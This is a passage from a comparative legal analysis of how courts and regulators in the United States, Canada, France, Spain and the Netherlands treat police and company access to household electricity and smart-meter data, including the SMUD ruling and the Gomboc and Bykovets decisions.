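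EFF's argument still has a gap, because SMUD already had the hourly readings and, under *Kyllo*, an inference from lawfully held data is not in itself a search. The residents therefore had to argue that the search was either SMUD's analysis for the police or its disclosure of the result. *Chatrie*, decided seven months later, might help a future customer argue that disclosure is a search.

*Naperville* also did not help the residents because Chang focused on the monthly figure. That case concerned continuous 15-minute readings, whereas in her view the Sacramento police had received only a total. The city had drawn the same distinction and added that Naperville ran its own utility, while Sacramento and SMUD were separate bodies. SMUD pointed to its hourly intervals and its opt-out. It also wrongly told the court that Naperville had been reporting its readings to law enforcement, when that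 city had promised to insist on a warrant or court order.

The mistake matters because the city argued, as a fallback, that any search in Sacramento would have been reasonable under *Naperville*. The *Naperville* court upheld the Illinois programme partly because utility staff reviewed the data with no aim of prosecuting anyone. The Sacramento lists were meant to find people who were breaking the law, so *Naperville* would have been a poor basis for upholding a search if Chang had found one.

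SMUD's remaining argument was that hourly readings are too coarse to invade anyone's privacy. It accused the residents' expert, Stephen Wicker, of changing his opinion for the case. SMUD said his draft report placed the risk in readings taken at least every 30 minutes, and that he extended this to hourly readings after the residents' lawyers edited the draft. That may be a reason to discount Wicker's evidence, but other evidence suggests that hourly readings are revealing. In the Austrian research on household traits, hourly data were almost as revealing as 15-minute data. SMUD's own staff also used hourly readings to look for lighting cycles and signs of power theft.

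SMUD also argued that it could not have conducted a search because it was not a law enforcement agency. But American courts have applied the Fourth Amendment to other government bodies, including housing inspectors in *Camara* and a city utility in *Naperville*.

### Who won, and what SMUD must stop doing

The result was more mixed than EFF's description of a victory over a dragnet might suggest. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), which Chang signed on 8 January, divides it as follows:

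| Claim | Against SMUD | Against the city |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in breach of section 8381 | Residents won | City won |
| Unreasonable search under the state constitution | SMUD won | City won |

The city had argued that section 8381 restricts utilities but does not forbid anyone to ask them for data. This follows from the wording of the law. It made little practical difference to the residents, because the police cannot obtain the lists if SMUD may not provide them.

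Only Nguyen and Khurshid Khoja, a Sacramento lawyer who advises cannabis businesses, obtained relief. The judge found that the Asian American Liberation Network, the community group the case is named after, had not shown standing, a sufficient legal interest to sue.

The network had joined the case because of the programme's alleged effect on Asian residents. According to EFF, the city imposed nearly $100 million in cannabis fines on property owners in two years, more than 85 percent of it on owners of Asian descent. EFF also said that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists. SMUD denied any scheme to target Asian customers and said that the residents had largely dropped the allegation. The court made no finding about the allegation in its judgment.

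Chang also issued a writ of mandate, an order requiring a public body to carry out its legal duty. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) orders SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code under the investigation exception when there is no ongoing investigation. SMUD had 60 days to report what it had done to comply. The writ does not affect requests about named customers. If police are investigating a particular house, they can still ask for its usage data under the public records law without going to a judge. The writ also does not prevent SMUD from analysing hourly readings for its own purposes.

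The police had stopped making these requests before the ruling, and the city said it had made none since November 2024. SMUD believed the campaign had ended because California had decriminalised marijuana. After the ruling, SMUD said it would "happily comply" and was grateful to be free of such labour-intensive requests.

EFF and its co-counsel then asked for about $2.09 million in legal fees. In its *Notice of Motion to Strike or, Alternatively, to Tax Costs* (2026), the Sacramento Municipal Utility District objected to paying even the residents' other costs of about $19,900, arguing that the residents had lost most of their claims.

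In the same filing, SMUD said the residents' lawyers had mentioned a "high likelihood" of an appeal at the hearing. No appeal is mentioned in the lawyers' March 2026 fee motion or on EFF's page on the case, and the longest period California normally allows for an appeal, 180 days from judgment, ended in July 2026. Without an appeal, the ruling remains a single trial judge's decision, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow. EFF advises that utilities throughout California now cannot disclose usage data to police without evidence of a particular crime. That is a sensible reading of section 8381, but no higher court has confirmed it.

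## Canada: recorders placed on a suspect's power line

Police in Calgary, Alberta, asked the local utility to take new measurements by fitting a recorder to the power line of one suspected house, whereas SMUD searched hourly readings that it already had. In *R. v. Gomboc (D.J.)* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed this without a warrant by seven votes to two, but the seven judges did not agree on a reason. Appeal courts in Ontario and Alberta have since reached different results on power data.

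Section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects everyone against "unreasonable search or seizure". The first step resembles the American one. Penney, a law professor at the University of Alberta, notes that there is no search without a reasonable expectation of privacy. Canadian judges decide whether that expectation exists by looking at all the circumstances, including the place, how intimate the information is and what the law allows a company to disclose. They also consider the fact that a company holds the information, but this does not settle the question the way it often does under the American third-party doctrine.

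### Billing records and heat images

The Supreme Court of Canada had already decided two cases about energy and the home. In *R. v. Plant* (1993), it held that police could check a home's electricity billing records without a warrant. The court said Section 8 protects a "biographical core of personal information" that people in a free society would want to keep from the state. The judges thought the amount of power a home used revealed too little about its occupants to belong to that core.

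In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed police to scan a home from the air with a heat camera, three years after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a similar scan in *Kyllo*. The image showed that parts of the building were warm but not why. Justice Ian Binnie wrote that an expectation of privacy is "a normative rather than a descriptive standard", meaning that judges should ask what privacy people ought to have.

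A large power bill or a warm wall means little to police until they combine it with something else, such as a tip about the address. In both cases, however, the judges mainly considered what the record revealed by itself, rather than what police could infer by combining it with facts they already knew. *Gomboc* divided the court partly because a recording of power use over several days supports much stronger inferences than a bill does.

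### Five days of readings in Calgary

In January 2004, an officer in Daniel Gomboc's neighbourhood on another matter noticed that his roof, unlike the others nearby, had no snow. Moisture had stained the curtains, and heavy condensation covered the windows. According to ABlawg, the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, drug officers then visited, smelled growing cannabis and described the house as sweating profusely. They watched the house, questioned neighbours and asked the utility, Enmax, to install a digital recording ammeter (DRA). They had no warrant, and Enmax did not require one.

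A DRA measures the current flowing into a house over time, in steps of one amp, or about 0.24 kW at 240 volts. Enmax fitted it in a transformer box near, but not on, Gomboc's property and left it there for five days. If a grower's lamps drew 20 amps, for example, they would add 4.8 kW to the house's load, starting and stopping at the same times each day. DWW's *Supreme Court of Canada Considers Privacy of Utility Customer Data* explains that the suspicious pattern was a lighting cycle of 12 or 18 hours, as it later was in Sacramento.

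Enmax gave the police a graph of Gomboc's electricity use. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Foiled Again* describes how the police used it, together with the smell and appearance of the house, to get a search warrant. They found a large quantity of cannabis. At trial the prosecution conceded that the other observations alone would not have justified the warrant, which made the recorder's graph decisive. Stewart (2011), in *Normative Foundations for Reasonable Expectations of Privacy*, notes that some people questioned whether this concession was wise.

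The trial judge held that Gomboc had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the readings and convicted him. Alberta's appeal court disagreed, two to one, and ordered a new trial. Justice Martin, writing for the majority, considered a DRA "more intrusive and revealing" than the heat camera in *Tessling*. The prosecution then appealed to the Supreme Court.

### Too little information to be private

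Justice Marie Deschamps wrote for four of the nine judges, who would have allowed the recording mainly because it revealed so little. In her view, the only reliable inference the readings supported about the occupants or their activities was that somebody was growing cannabis. She considered the readings no more revealing than the bills in *Plant* or the heat image in *Tessling*. Deschamps accepted that the police were interested in a home, but thought this was no reason to exaggerate the technique's actual impact. She also argued that using a DRA can protect a suspect from more intrusive methods.

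An Alberta regulation also counted against Gomboc. It let a utility give customer information to police investigating an offence, unless the customer had expressly asked it not to, and Gomboc had made no such request. Deschamps reasoned that because Enmax could have installed a recorder on its own initiative and passed on the results, it made no difference that the police had asked for one.

The exception for cannabis is the weakest part of her reasoning. Growing cannabis was an activity inside the home, and the graph was useful to police because it revealed that activity. The Supreme Court has also consistently held that an expectation of privacy does not depend on whether the person is doing something illegal. In *R. v. Kang-Brown* (2008), all the judges accepted that a bus passenger had a reasonable expectation of privacy in smells from his luggage that only a sniffer dog could detect.

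Her point about sparing people more intrusive methods has some force, since a recording that shows no lighting cycle might save an innocent household from a police search. But it could do so even if police needed a judge's permission to install the recorder. The dissenters answered that a search does not become constitutional just because the police could have used a more intrusive method.

### The regulation and the dissent

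Justice Rosalie Abella, joined by Justices Binnie and LeBel, agreed that Gomboc should lose but viewed the data very differently. She thought a DRA allowed a "strong and reliable inference" about what was happening inside a home, and that it revealed more than billing records. She also cited a 2009 report on privacy and smart grids from Ontario's privacy commissioner. She thought concern about using DRAs without a warrant was well founded. But she ruled against Gomboc because the Alberta regulation made it unreasonable for a customer who had not requested confidentiality to expect it.

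Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and Justice Morris Fish dissented. They thought an analyst could use DRA readings to make informed predictions about whether anyone was home, when the occupants slept and which appliances they used. In their view, the recording intruded on privacy even if those predictions were not conclusive.

The dissenters also rejected the argument based on the regulation. They reasoned that a trucker should know the rules of a heavily regulated trade, but that an ordinary person signing up for electricity cannot be expected to study a complex scheme aimed mostly at companies. Abella thought this made the test depend too much on what a particular customer knew. Stewart replies that the test is still objective because the dissenters were asking what a reasonable customer would know.

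The two dissenters' other, stronger objection was that the information "did not exist prior to the police action" (quoted in TheCourt.ca's *Gomboc, Continued*). A rule that lets a utility share what it knows about a customer does not obviously let police direct the utility to collect more. The dissenters compared Enmax to a plumber whom police ask to note what is in a bathroom while repairing the toilet.

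### Why no single reason had a majority

Gomboc lost by seven votes to two, but neither explanation for that result got more than four votes, short of the five needed for a majority of the nine judges.

| | Deschamps (4 judges) | Abella (3 judges) | McLachlin and Fish (2 judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the readings revealed about the home | Too little to be private | Enough for a strong inference | Private activity |
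| Effect of the regulation | One factor against Gomboc | Decisive against Gomboc | Did not remove his privacy |
| Did Gomboc have a reasonable expectation of privacy? | No | No | Yes |

*R v Gomboc* (2011), a York University law school blog post, counts five judges who found a reasonable expectation of privacy in DRA evidence. That goes slightly too far, because Abella avoided saying expressly what she would have held without the regulation, which she did not need to decide. But five judges thought the recording revealed a good deal about the home. If Gomboc had asked Enmax to keep his information confidential, he might well have won five to four.

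Stewart traces the disagreement to two ways of thinking about privacy. Under what he calls the risk approach, people lose protection if others could get the information. Under the surveillance approach, judges ask whether the state should be free to use the technique without legal authority. Stewart prefers the second and relies on *R. v. Duarte* (1990), in which police recorded a suspect's conversation with an informer in the informer's apartment. The informer was free to repeat the conversation in court, but most of the judges held that recording it required judicial authorisation, because otherwise the state could record anyone's private conversations at will.

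*Duarte* is a good answer to Deschamps's argument that Enmax could have made the recording itself. A utility that might notice something odd and report it threatens privacy much less than a power to have any house monitored on request. Abella was worried about unchecked surveillance, but her rule left most customers unprotected unless they knew to object. Stewart also points out that Binnie was inconsistent. In *R. v. Patrick* (2009), Binnie had held that a by-law against taking other people's rubbish gave the rubbish's owner no expectation of privacy, yet in *Gomboc* he joined Abella in holding that a regulation could take one away.

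### Horizon's "usual practice" in Ontario

*R. v. Orlandis-Habsburgo*, a 2017 case in Ontario's Court of Appeal, involved no regulation like Alberta's. An employee of Horizon Utilities looked through consumption data for patterns of high and low use, and routinely told the police when he suspected that a customer was growing cannabis. Energy Regulation Quarterly's *Ontario Court of Appeal Clarifies Privacy Obligations for Utilities* describes how this became a "usual practice". Sometimes Horizon volunteered data, and sometimes the police asked for it, often without a court order. If the police wanted more detail, Horizon always provided it. In this case, Horizon sent the police data on a rented house, which they used to get a search warrant, and they found cannabis plants.

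The trial judge thought the data revealed nothing about the tenants' biographical core. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the tenants had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Aird & Berlis' *Ontario Court of Appeal Established New Privacy Rights* quotes the court's holding that energy data could qualify for protection if it was "capable of supporting inferences that certain activities are going on inside a home". The judges considered both the figures and what somebody could infer from them.

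This clearly departed from Deschamps's approach in *Gomboc*, but the Ontario judges were free to do so because only four Supreme Court judges had considered such data too uninformative to be private. The contract also differed from the one in *Gomboc*. Under its privacy policy, Horizon would use and disclose personal information to provide its services, with six exceptions for disclosure to others. Its licence also forbade it to use information obtained for one purpose for any other purpose without the customer's written consent. The industry code, however, allowed utilities to tell police about possible unauthorised use of power. The court found these documents consistent with an expectation of privacy, but did not find that they created one on their own.

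The court then considered whether two privacy statutes authorised the cooperation with police. A federal act allows an organisation to give information to officials who identify their lawful authority to obtain it, and to report a suspected offence on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds. An Ontario act on municipal bodies allows disclosure to help a police investigation. It appeared broader because police do not have to identify a legal power to demand the information.

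The judges read both narrowly. Under the Ontario act, a utility had to receive a specific request about a particular criminal investigation and make its own informed decision. Under the federal act, an organisation volunteering information had to decide for itself that there were reasonable grounds to suspect a crime. Horizon had instead passed on whatever it thought might interest the police. Judge Chang later interpreted California's exception for an "ongoing investigation" similarly, but that ruling was based on a statute, while the Ontario judges also found a breach of the constitution.

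The court still dismissed the tenants' appeal. Under section 24(2) of the Charter, Canadian courts exclude unconstitutionally obtained evidence only if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. The court refused to exclude the evidence here because of the state of the law when the police acted. Police who later relied on the same kind of arrangement would find it harder to make that argument.

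### Alberta, and the effect of Bykovets

Alberta's appeal court followed *Gomboc* in *Alberta v. Bassett* (2022). The Calgary police had received a tip that Dennis Bassett was using a medical marijuana licence to run a trafficking operation. They again asked Enmax to install a DRA, and later seized 164 plants and a large sum of money. Jenna Andrus, who wanted the money back, argued that later Supreme Court decisions had overtaken *Gomboc*. Canadian Lawyer's *Data collected from marijuana traffickers not subject to reasonable expectation of privacy* (2022) reports that the judges replied that the Supreme Court had discussed *Gomboc* in those decisions without suggesting it was no longer valid. They added that the readings were not private even if Enmax had acted as an agent of the police.

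That argument may be harder to defend after *R. v. Bykovets*, which the Supreme Court decided 5–4 on 1 March 2024. Police investigating fraudulent purchases from an online liquor store had asked its payment processor for the buyers' IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. According to Mondaq's *SCC Weighs In on IP Addresses as Personal Information*, a police request for an IP address is a search that requires judicial authorisation.

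An IP address reveals very little until someone connects it with other information. According to York University's *R v Bykovets*, the majority looked at what the police were "really after", the link between particular online activity and a person. The dissenters compared an IP address to a fingerprint at a crime scene, which means nothing until police match it with something else. *How private is an IP address?* (2024), a New Zealand law blog post, notes that they also insisted on judging the actual facts rather than hypothetical ones. Their concern is reasonable, because almost any fact can reveal something private if an investigator has enough other information.

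*Bykovets* did not concern electricity, and no appeal court appears to have applied it to energy data yet, but its reasoning fits a DRA well. The Calgary police wanted Gomboc's readings only to find out whether he was growing cannabis, which they inferred from the graph together with the snowless roof and the smell. Linking power readings to a person also takes less additional information than linking an IP address, because the utility already has the customer's name and address.

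The same reasoning applies less strongly to the billing records in *Plant*, because police would need much more evidence to infer an activity from them. A court could therefore protect detailed recordings because of the inferences they support, without protecting every electricity bill. In Alberta, a customer would also have to overcome the disclosure regulation, which Abella and two other judges treated as decisive.

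## European decisions on smart meters: France, Spain and the Netherlands

European data protection law applies whenever anyone handles readings that relate to an identifiable person, whereas American and Canadian courts first ask whether the state conducted a search. European disputes are therefore about who may collect which readings, for what purpose and on what legal basis. Customers do not have to prove that the readings reveal anything intimate for the law to apply, although data that do usually get stricter protection.

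The main decisions in France, Spain and the Netherlands have very different legal force, and only one of them is a court judgment:

| Year | Decision | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The Dutch Senate declines to pass bills for compulsory smart meters | Political decision about draft laws |
| 2012 | The French regulator, the CNIL, recommends limits on detailed readings | Guidance, partly taken up in later French rules |
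| 2018 and 2020 | The CNIL publishes formal notices to three suppliers | Orders to comply, with penalties possible if a company ignores them |
| 2019 | The Spanish Supreme Court rules on hourly readings | Binding judgment |
| 2026 | The Spanish data protection agency reports on draft rules for gas meters | Advice to the government |

### The French recommendation on load curves

The CNIL adopted its recommendation in November 2012, when France planned to install smart meters in about 35 million homes by 2020. These meters keep a running total of consumption, which suppliers already used for billing. They can also produce a load curve, a record of power use at regular intervals. The recommendation covered only load curves that grid operators collect through the meters. It did not cover devices that customers attach to their own wiring and control themselves, even if these devices take more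 detailed readings.

Suppliers and other companies needed the customer's separate, express consent for each service that used a load curve. The grid operator did not need consent to use load curves to maintain its network, but the CNIL recommended that it collect them only after detecting a supply problem. Operators could already find the faulty stretch of a network from voltage changes and power cuts, so continuously recording every home's load curve would be disproportionate. Once an operator had located the problem, the load curves of the homes on that line could help it decide which points to reinforce. The Seventh Circuit did not apply this kind of proportionality test in *Naperville*.

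A ministerial order already required French meters to be able to record use every 10, 30 or 60 minutes. The CNIL proposed a technical block to prevent the grid operator's system from collecting readings at intervals shorter than 10 minutes. It also wanted the default settings to be as protective as possible and any change to them to be justified.

The 10-minute minimum interval would still have allowed 144 readings a day, compared with 96 in Naperville. It therefore did little to hide a household's routine, and consent was the more important protection. The minimum did firmly rule out much faster readings, whereas the *Naperville* judges warned about shorter intervals without giving a figure.

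The CNIL also recommended that companies delete a load curve once they had finished the task they collected it for, such as fixing a fault or working out a suitable tariff. Staff who could see running totals would not automatically be able to see load curves, and companies would keep a record of each access for 12 months. Under the French rules, recording personal data counts as processing, even if the data never leave the meter.

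### Which French readings need consent

CNIL's *EDF et ENGIE* (2020) summarises the rules that had developed by February 2020. People often describe them as allowing daily totals by default and requiring consent for anything more detailed. That is correct for the grid operator, but suppliers face a stricter rule:

| Reading | Grid operator | Electricity supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly total | No consent needed | No consent needed, for billing |
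| Daily total | No consent needed | Consent needed |
| Hourly or half-hourly readings | Consent needed, except occasionally for public-service tasks | Consent needed |

The grid operator collects daily totals so that customers can look up their past consumption free of charge. The exception for public-service tasks covers work such as maintaining the network or connecting renewable energy. A meter can also store hourly readings without sending them to anyone. Other companies, such as insulation sellers, need the customer's consent to obtain detailed readings.

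Daily totals of electricity use hide a household's routine within the day, but totals over several days can still reveal a holiday. That is one good reason to require consent before suppliers get daily totals too.

In the Assemblée nationale's *Respect du RGPD par les compteurs Linky*, a written answer of December 2020, the French government explained that customers can later use their online account to switch off the collection of detailed readings and ask for their deletion. It also said that French administrative courts had regularly found smart meters compatible with data protection and privacy rules, relying partly on the CNIL's recommendations. Those rulings concerned the meters themselves, whereas the CNIL's notices concerned what suppliers did with the data.

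### Direct Energie: what customers thought they were accepting

On 27 March 2018 the CNIL published a formal notice to the supplier Direct Energie. According to Mole's *GDPR and smart meters*, the company asked Enedis, the distribution network operator, for customers' hourly or half-hourly readings when their smart meters were installed. Direct Energie had asked customers to agree, at the same time, to the activation of the meter and the collection of their data.

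The CNIL objected that customers had no say over activation. Enedis would activate the meter regardless of their answer, so they could only choose whether Direct Energie received the readings. Direct Energie also told customers that detailed readings would make their bills more accurate, although it offered no tariff based on hourly use.

*Les compteurs Linky*, an article by the law firm CMS, describes two other faults. Direct Energie did not tell customers how often it would receive readings. It also informed customers before collecting daily totals but did not ask for their consent.

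The CNIL also considered whether the company had a legal basis other than consent. Hourly readings were not necessary for the contract, because Direct Energie supplied electricity and billed for it monthly. The company's legitimate interests did not justify the collection either. The CNIL considered automatic collection of such intrusive data contrary to customers' interests, especially when no hourly tariff existed.

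This reasoning would be less convincing for a supplier whose prices change during the day, since it can't bill customers without knowing when they use power. But the CNIL's 2020 summary of the French rules requires suppliers to get the customer's agreement before collecting hourly data, and it makes no exception for suppliers with such prices.

Direct Energie (2018) replied on the day of publication that it did ask customers for express authorisation, and that they received several emails and letters, including one specifically about recording their load curves. This was not enough to answer the CNIL's doubt that customers had understood what they were authorising.

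The company had three months to comply and risked a fine of up to €3 million. The CNIL later closed the notice. CMS reported in July 2018 that the regulator had imposed no penalty. CMS thought the CNIL had publicised the case mainly because so many customers were affected, not because the faults were especially serious.

The CNIL applied French law as it stood before the GDPR took effect in May 2018. But that law's requirements for consent were similar to the GDPR's, and the CNIL used much the same reasoning against two larger suppliers less than two years later.

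### EDF and Engie: one box for several uses

The CNIL issued notices to EDF and Engie on 31 December 2019 and published them on 11 February 2020. Inspectors found that both companies were generally moving towards compliance. The companies asked for consent and had set limits on how long they kept data, but the CNIL found fault with both the consent requests and the limits.

Each company used a single tick box for daily and half-hourly consumption, so a customer who wanted to see daily totals online also had to let the supplier collect half-hourly readings. With EDF, ticking the box also meant accepting personalised advice on saving energy. The GDPR requires specific consent, so customers should have been able to accept each of these uses separately.

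The CNIL also found the explanations inadequate. EDF's form referred to "daily electricity consumption (every 30 min)", which confused a daily total with 48 half-hourly readings. Engie did not explain the difference clearly enough before asking for consent.

The companies had different problems with retention:

| | What the company kept | The CNIL's objection |
|---|---|---|
| EDF | Daily and half-hourly readings for five years after a contract ended, in its everyday database | Half-hourly readings were not needed for billing, and the duty to show customers their history lasted only three years from consent |
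| Engie | Monthly totals for three years after a contract ended, then for eight more years in an archive | Marketing to former customers required their contact details, not their consumption, and they could view the data online for only one year |

European law protects even monthly totals of power use, which American judges gave no constitutional protection in *McIntyre* or in the Sacramento case. The CNIL allowed Engie to collect monthly totals for billing, but objected to it keeping them for 11 years after the customer had left without a reason to do so.

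EDF and Engie each had three months to comply, but the CNIL extended EDF's deadline because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The regulator closed EDF's case on 15 February 2021. According to CNIL's *Compteurs communicants LINKY* (2021), EDF's customers could now accept daily monitoring without accepting half-hourly monitoring.

According to CNIL's closing letter, *Décision 2019-035 du 15 février 2021* (2021), EDF would collect only monthly totals from customers who ticked nothing. In October and November 2020, the company erased the data it had recorded before the notice for all customers who had refused under the new procedure or had not answered. It also agreed to keep daily readings for three years and more detailed ones for two. Monthly totals could stay in its everyday database for up to three years and in an archive for four more, with longer periods for unpaid bills.

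The CNIL warned EDF that it could begin penalty proceedings without another notice if the faults continued or returned. The notice brought EDF into compliance without a fine and led to the deletion of data the company already held.

### Spain: can a meter code identify a person?

The Spanish Supreme Court's ruling of 12 July 2019 settled whether hourly readings are personal data when they carry a meter code but no name. The ruling is more general than a formal notice, which applies to one company.

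The Spanish case began with a government decision of June 2015 that required local distribution companies to send each small customer's hourly readings to Red Eléctrica, which operates the national electricity system. The rule covered supply points with up to 15 kW of contracted power, which include most homes. Iberdrola's distribution company objected that Red Eléctrica had previously received only combined figures and would now be able to see what each customer did at home.

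Each set of readings came with a CUPS, a code of 20 to 22 letters and numbers that identifies the supply point rather than the customer. A lower court had ruled against Iberdrola in 2018 because the code alone did not reveal anyone's name and Red Eléctrica had no access to the distributors' database linking codes to names and addresses. The competition and energy regulator had reached the same conclusion in a 2016 report.

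In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1062/2019, de 12 de julio de 2019* (2019), the judges first considered what hourly readings could reveal to somebody who knew whose they were, such as when a person usually leaves home, returns and goes to sleep, and whether they live alone. The code attached to the readings contained no name, so the readings did not relate to an "identified" person, and the judges had to decide whether the person was "identifiable".

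They took the test from *Breyer* (2016), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether changing IP addresses were personal data for a website operator. A person can be identifiable even if the information needed to identify them is divided between several organisations, provided that somebody has a method they could reasonably use to combine it. A method is not reasonable if the law forbids it or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the real risk of identification is insignificant.

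Red Eléctrica had a lawful method:

1. The energy ministry or the competition regulator could ask it to check how distributors were reading certain meters.
2. Red Eléctrica could then ask the distributors for the information it needed, including the location of the meters, and they had to answer within 30 days.
3. Once it had an address, it could find out who lived there without much difficulty.

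Iberdrola suggested that an inspector could easily identify people by reading the names on the letterboxes or asking the caretaker. Red Eléctrica replied that its inspections concerned equipment and that it had no intention of identifying anyone.

The judges accepted that nobody had yet carried out such an inspection, but they still held that the hourly readings and their codes were personal data. A real and lawful possibility of identifying the customer was enough, even if Red Eléctrica never used it.

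This approach to identifiability is sensible because a household's privacy would be fragile if it depended on the current intentions of a company that could obtain the address whenever the ministry ordered an inspection. But the result could have been different if Red Eléctrica had had no lawful way to learn the address.

In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the Court of Justice confirmed that data without names are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. Their status can depend on what the recipient could reasonably find out. Hourly readings with coded labels could therefore be personal data for the distributor that holds the customer register, but not for a researcher who has no realistic way to identify the homes. But removing the names is not enough by itself, because somebody may be able to match a distinctive pattern of use with other information.

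### Why Iberdrola still lost

The judges dismissed Iberdrola's appeal even though they agreed that the readings were personal data. Spanish law at the time allowed a company to pass on personal data without consent if this was a necessary part of a legal relationship that the person had freely accepted. Electricity customers have one contract for supply and another for access to the network. Other laws required distributors to share information with the system operator, and required Red Eléctrica to supervise the measuring system and report fraud.

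Iberdrola argued that Red Eléctrica did not need individual readings because it had previously done the same job with combined figures. Red Eléctrica disputed that account and said that distributors already had to provide data as detailed as their meters recorded. The judges answered that the earlier practice did not make individual readings unnecessary, because better technology allowed more thorough checks and readings from each supply point made it easier to find faulty meters and other irregularities.

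This part of the ruling is less persuasive. Detailed data can be useful without being necessary, and the judges did not explain why Red Eléctrica could not start with combined figures and request individual readings when something looked wrong. The CNIL had recommended a similar approach to French grid operators seven years earlier.

The judges also relied on the fact that Red Eléctrica would learn a meter's location only during a specific investigation in the public interest. That helps to justify giving it the address, but distributors were sending it everyone's hourly readings all the time. The judges had just held that those readings were personal data even before any investigation began, so the constant transfer needed its own justification.

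The outcome resembles *Naperville*, where the court held that collecting the data was a search, but a reasonable and therefore lawful one. In both cases the judges found that the law protected the data but accepted a public body's or system operator's reasons for collecting them. Under the Spanish ruling, any later use of the readings must still comply with data protection law, including purpose limitation. The ruling applied the law in force before the GDPR, but the GDPR's definition of personal data is similar, and Spain's data protection agency has since relied on the judgment.

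### Gas meters and the 2026 Spanish report

The agency (AEPD, 2026) used the ruling in a report on a draft government order for smart gas meters. The order would cover homes and other customers using up to 50,000 kWh of gas a year. The government has to ask for the report, but the agency's suggestions are not binding.

The AEPD concluded that the new consumption records would be personal data. Gas customers would be easier to identify than electricity customers had been for Red Eléctrica, because every registered gas supplier has free access to distributors' databases, which link the meter code to the customer's name and address. A supplier that obtained the readings of another supplier's customer could identify that customer by looking up the code.

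A Spanish decree of February 2026 prevents electricity suppliers from seeing information in the supply database that directly identifies the customer, such as their name and home address. According to the AEPD, the previous decree also withheld the address of the supply point, but the new one does not. That could matter because the Supreme Court thought an address was enough to find the occupant without much difficulty.

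The report also shows that the legal basis for using meter data depends on the company. The gas distributor needs no consent to read the meter because Spanish law requires it to measure consumption, but a company with no contract with the customer does need consent. The AEPD repeated its view from a 2015 report on electricity that passing hourly readings to such companies was invasive enough to justify requiring express consent.

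The draft would require the customer's own supplier to get express consent before seeing the consumption data. The AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, pointed out that this makes sense only if the supplier can prepare a bill without the data. If it cannot, customers have no real choice, and the contract or a legal duty is a better legal basis. The agency advised using a basis other than consent where possible, because consent is not freely given if refusing it has serious consequences.

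This differs in emphasis from the CNIL's approach, which made consent the main protection for detailed readings. Consent works well for an optional service such as energy-saving advice. But when a supplier needs the data to calculate the price, asking for consent can suggest a choice that customers do not have, which was part of the problem at Direct Energie.

The draft gas order would also let public bodies obtain anonymous consumption data, combined at least by census district, for statistics and energy saving. The AEPD thought combining data by district was not enough to guarantee anonymity. Data from a district with very few gas customers, for example, might reveal a good deal about each of them. A distributor would still have to assess whether anyone could identify the customers, and if someone did, the distributor would have disclosed personal data without a legal basis.

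### The Dutch Senate and compulsory meters

In the Netherlands, the main dispute took place before the smart meter law took effect. In July 2008, the lower house passed two bills that would have made the meters compulsory. Cuijpers and Koops (2012), in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, describe a system that would have sent grid operators electricity readings every 15 minutes and gas readings every hour. Refusing a meter would have been an offence, punishable by a fine of up to €17,000 or up to six months in prison.

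The Dutch data protection authority had reviewed the plans and, after the government amended them, concluded that they complied with the national data protection act. The Dutch consumers' association commissioned Tilburg University, where Cuijpers and Koops worked, to test the plans separately against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The Tilburg researchers found that the government had not shown, as Article 8 requires, why the detailed readings or the obligation to accept a meter were necessary. They also questioned whether European law required compulsory installation.

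The government replied that the meters would save energy and contribute to the country's economic well-being, an aim that Article 8 allows. It also argued that the bills passed the necessity test and that a European directive on energy efficiency required the meters.

In the Dutch Senate debate on 7 April 2009, Senator Reuten of the Socialist Party argued that the data protection authority had tested the bill only against the data protection act, so senators had to apply Article 8 themselves (Eerste Kamer, 2009). He noted that the minister accepted that the bill interfered with privacy, which left the question of whether the interference was justified.

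The debate in the Senate (Eerste Kamer) ended without a vote, although people often say that the Senate voted the bills down. The minister promised an amending bill, and according to the Senate's record, senators would vote only after receiving it. In a letter that spring, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken explained that the amendment would remove the penalty for refusing a meter, and acknowledged that customers would then in effect no longer have to accept one.

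The revised Dutch law passed in 2011. According to Cuijpers and Koops, households could refuse a smart meter or have one installed but ask the grid operator not to read it remotely. If they accepted remote reading, the operator would by default read the meter only at limited times, such as for the annual bill or when they moved house. More detailed collection required their permission.

Giving customers a genuine choice solved much of the Article 8 problem because the Dutch government no longer had to prove that detailed readings were necessary for every household, including those that objected. The government had to offer this choice before it could get its law passed, whereas Judge Kanne only suggested that Naperville offer one.

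The Senate's resistance did not create a binding interpretation of Article 8, and a court might have accepted the original bills. But there was good reason to doubt the government's case. Even after the changes, Van Aubel and Poll, in *Smart metering in the Netherlands*, found the reasons for introducing the meters "less clear than one would expect or indeed hope". Without a clear purpose for detailed readings, a government will have trouble showing that it needs them.

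### Measuring the cable outside a house

The 2011 choices apply to readings from the household's meter, not to what a grid operator may measure on its own cables. Dutch operators can measure the load on a cable outside a building, a technique known as *netmeting*, and look for the regular 12-hour pattern of lamps used to grow cannabis. This can work even if the grower has bypassed the meter to steal electricity.

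Whether a measurement is lawful under Article 8 depends heavily on why the operator takes it. An operator looking for stolen power is protecting its own network. If police ask for the measurement because of a tip about cannabis, the operator is collecting evidence for them, much as Enmax did in *Gomboc*. Police would then need a sufficiently clear legal basis for the interference with the occupants' private life.

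Dutch criminal procedure allows a prosecutor to order a company to hand over recorded data, and a separate provision covers data that the company will process after the order. The power to obtain data may not extend to having a company create new data by attaching equipment to a cable. The dissenters in *Gomboc* raised a similar objection.

A measurement may also cover several homes on the same cable. It then reveals less about any one household, but it includes people nobody suspects. If it shows a 12-hour pattern, the operator may have to measure individual connections to find the source, and each further measurement would need its own justification.

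### EU rules on sharing meter data

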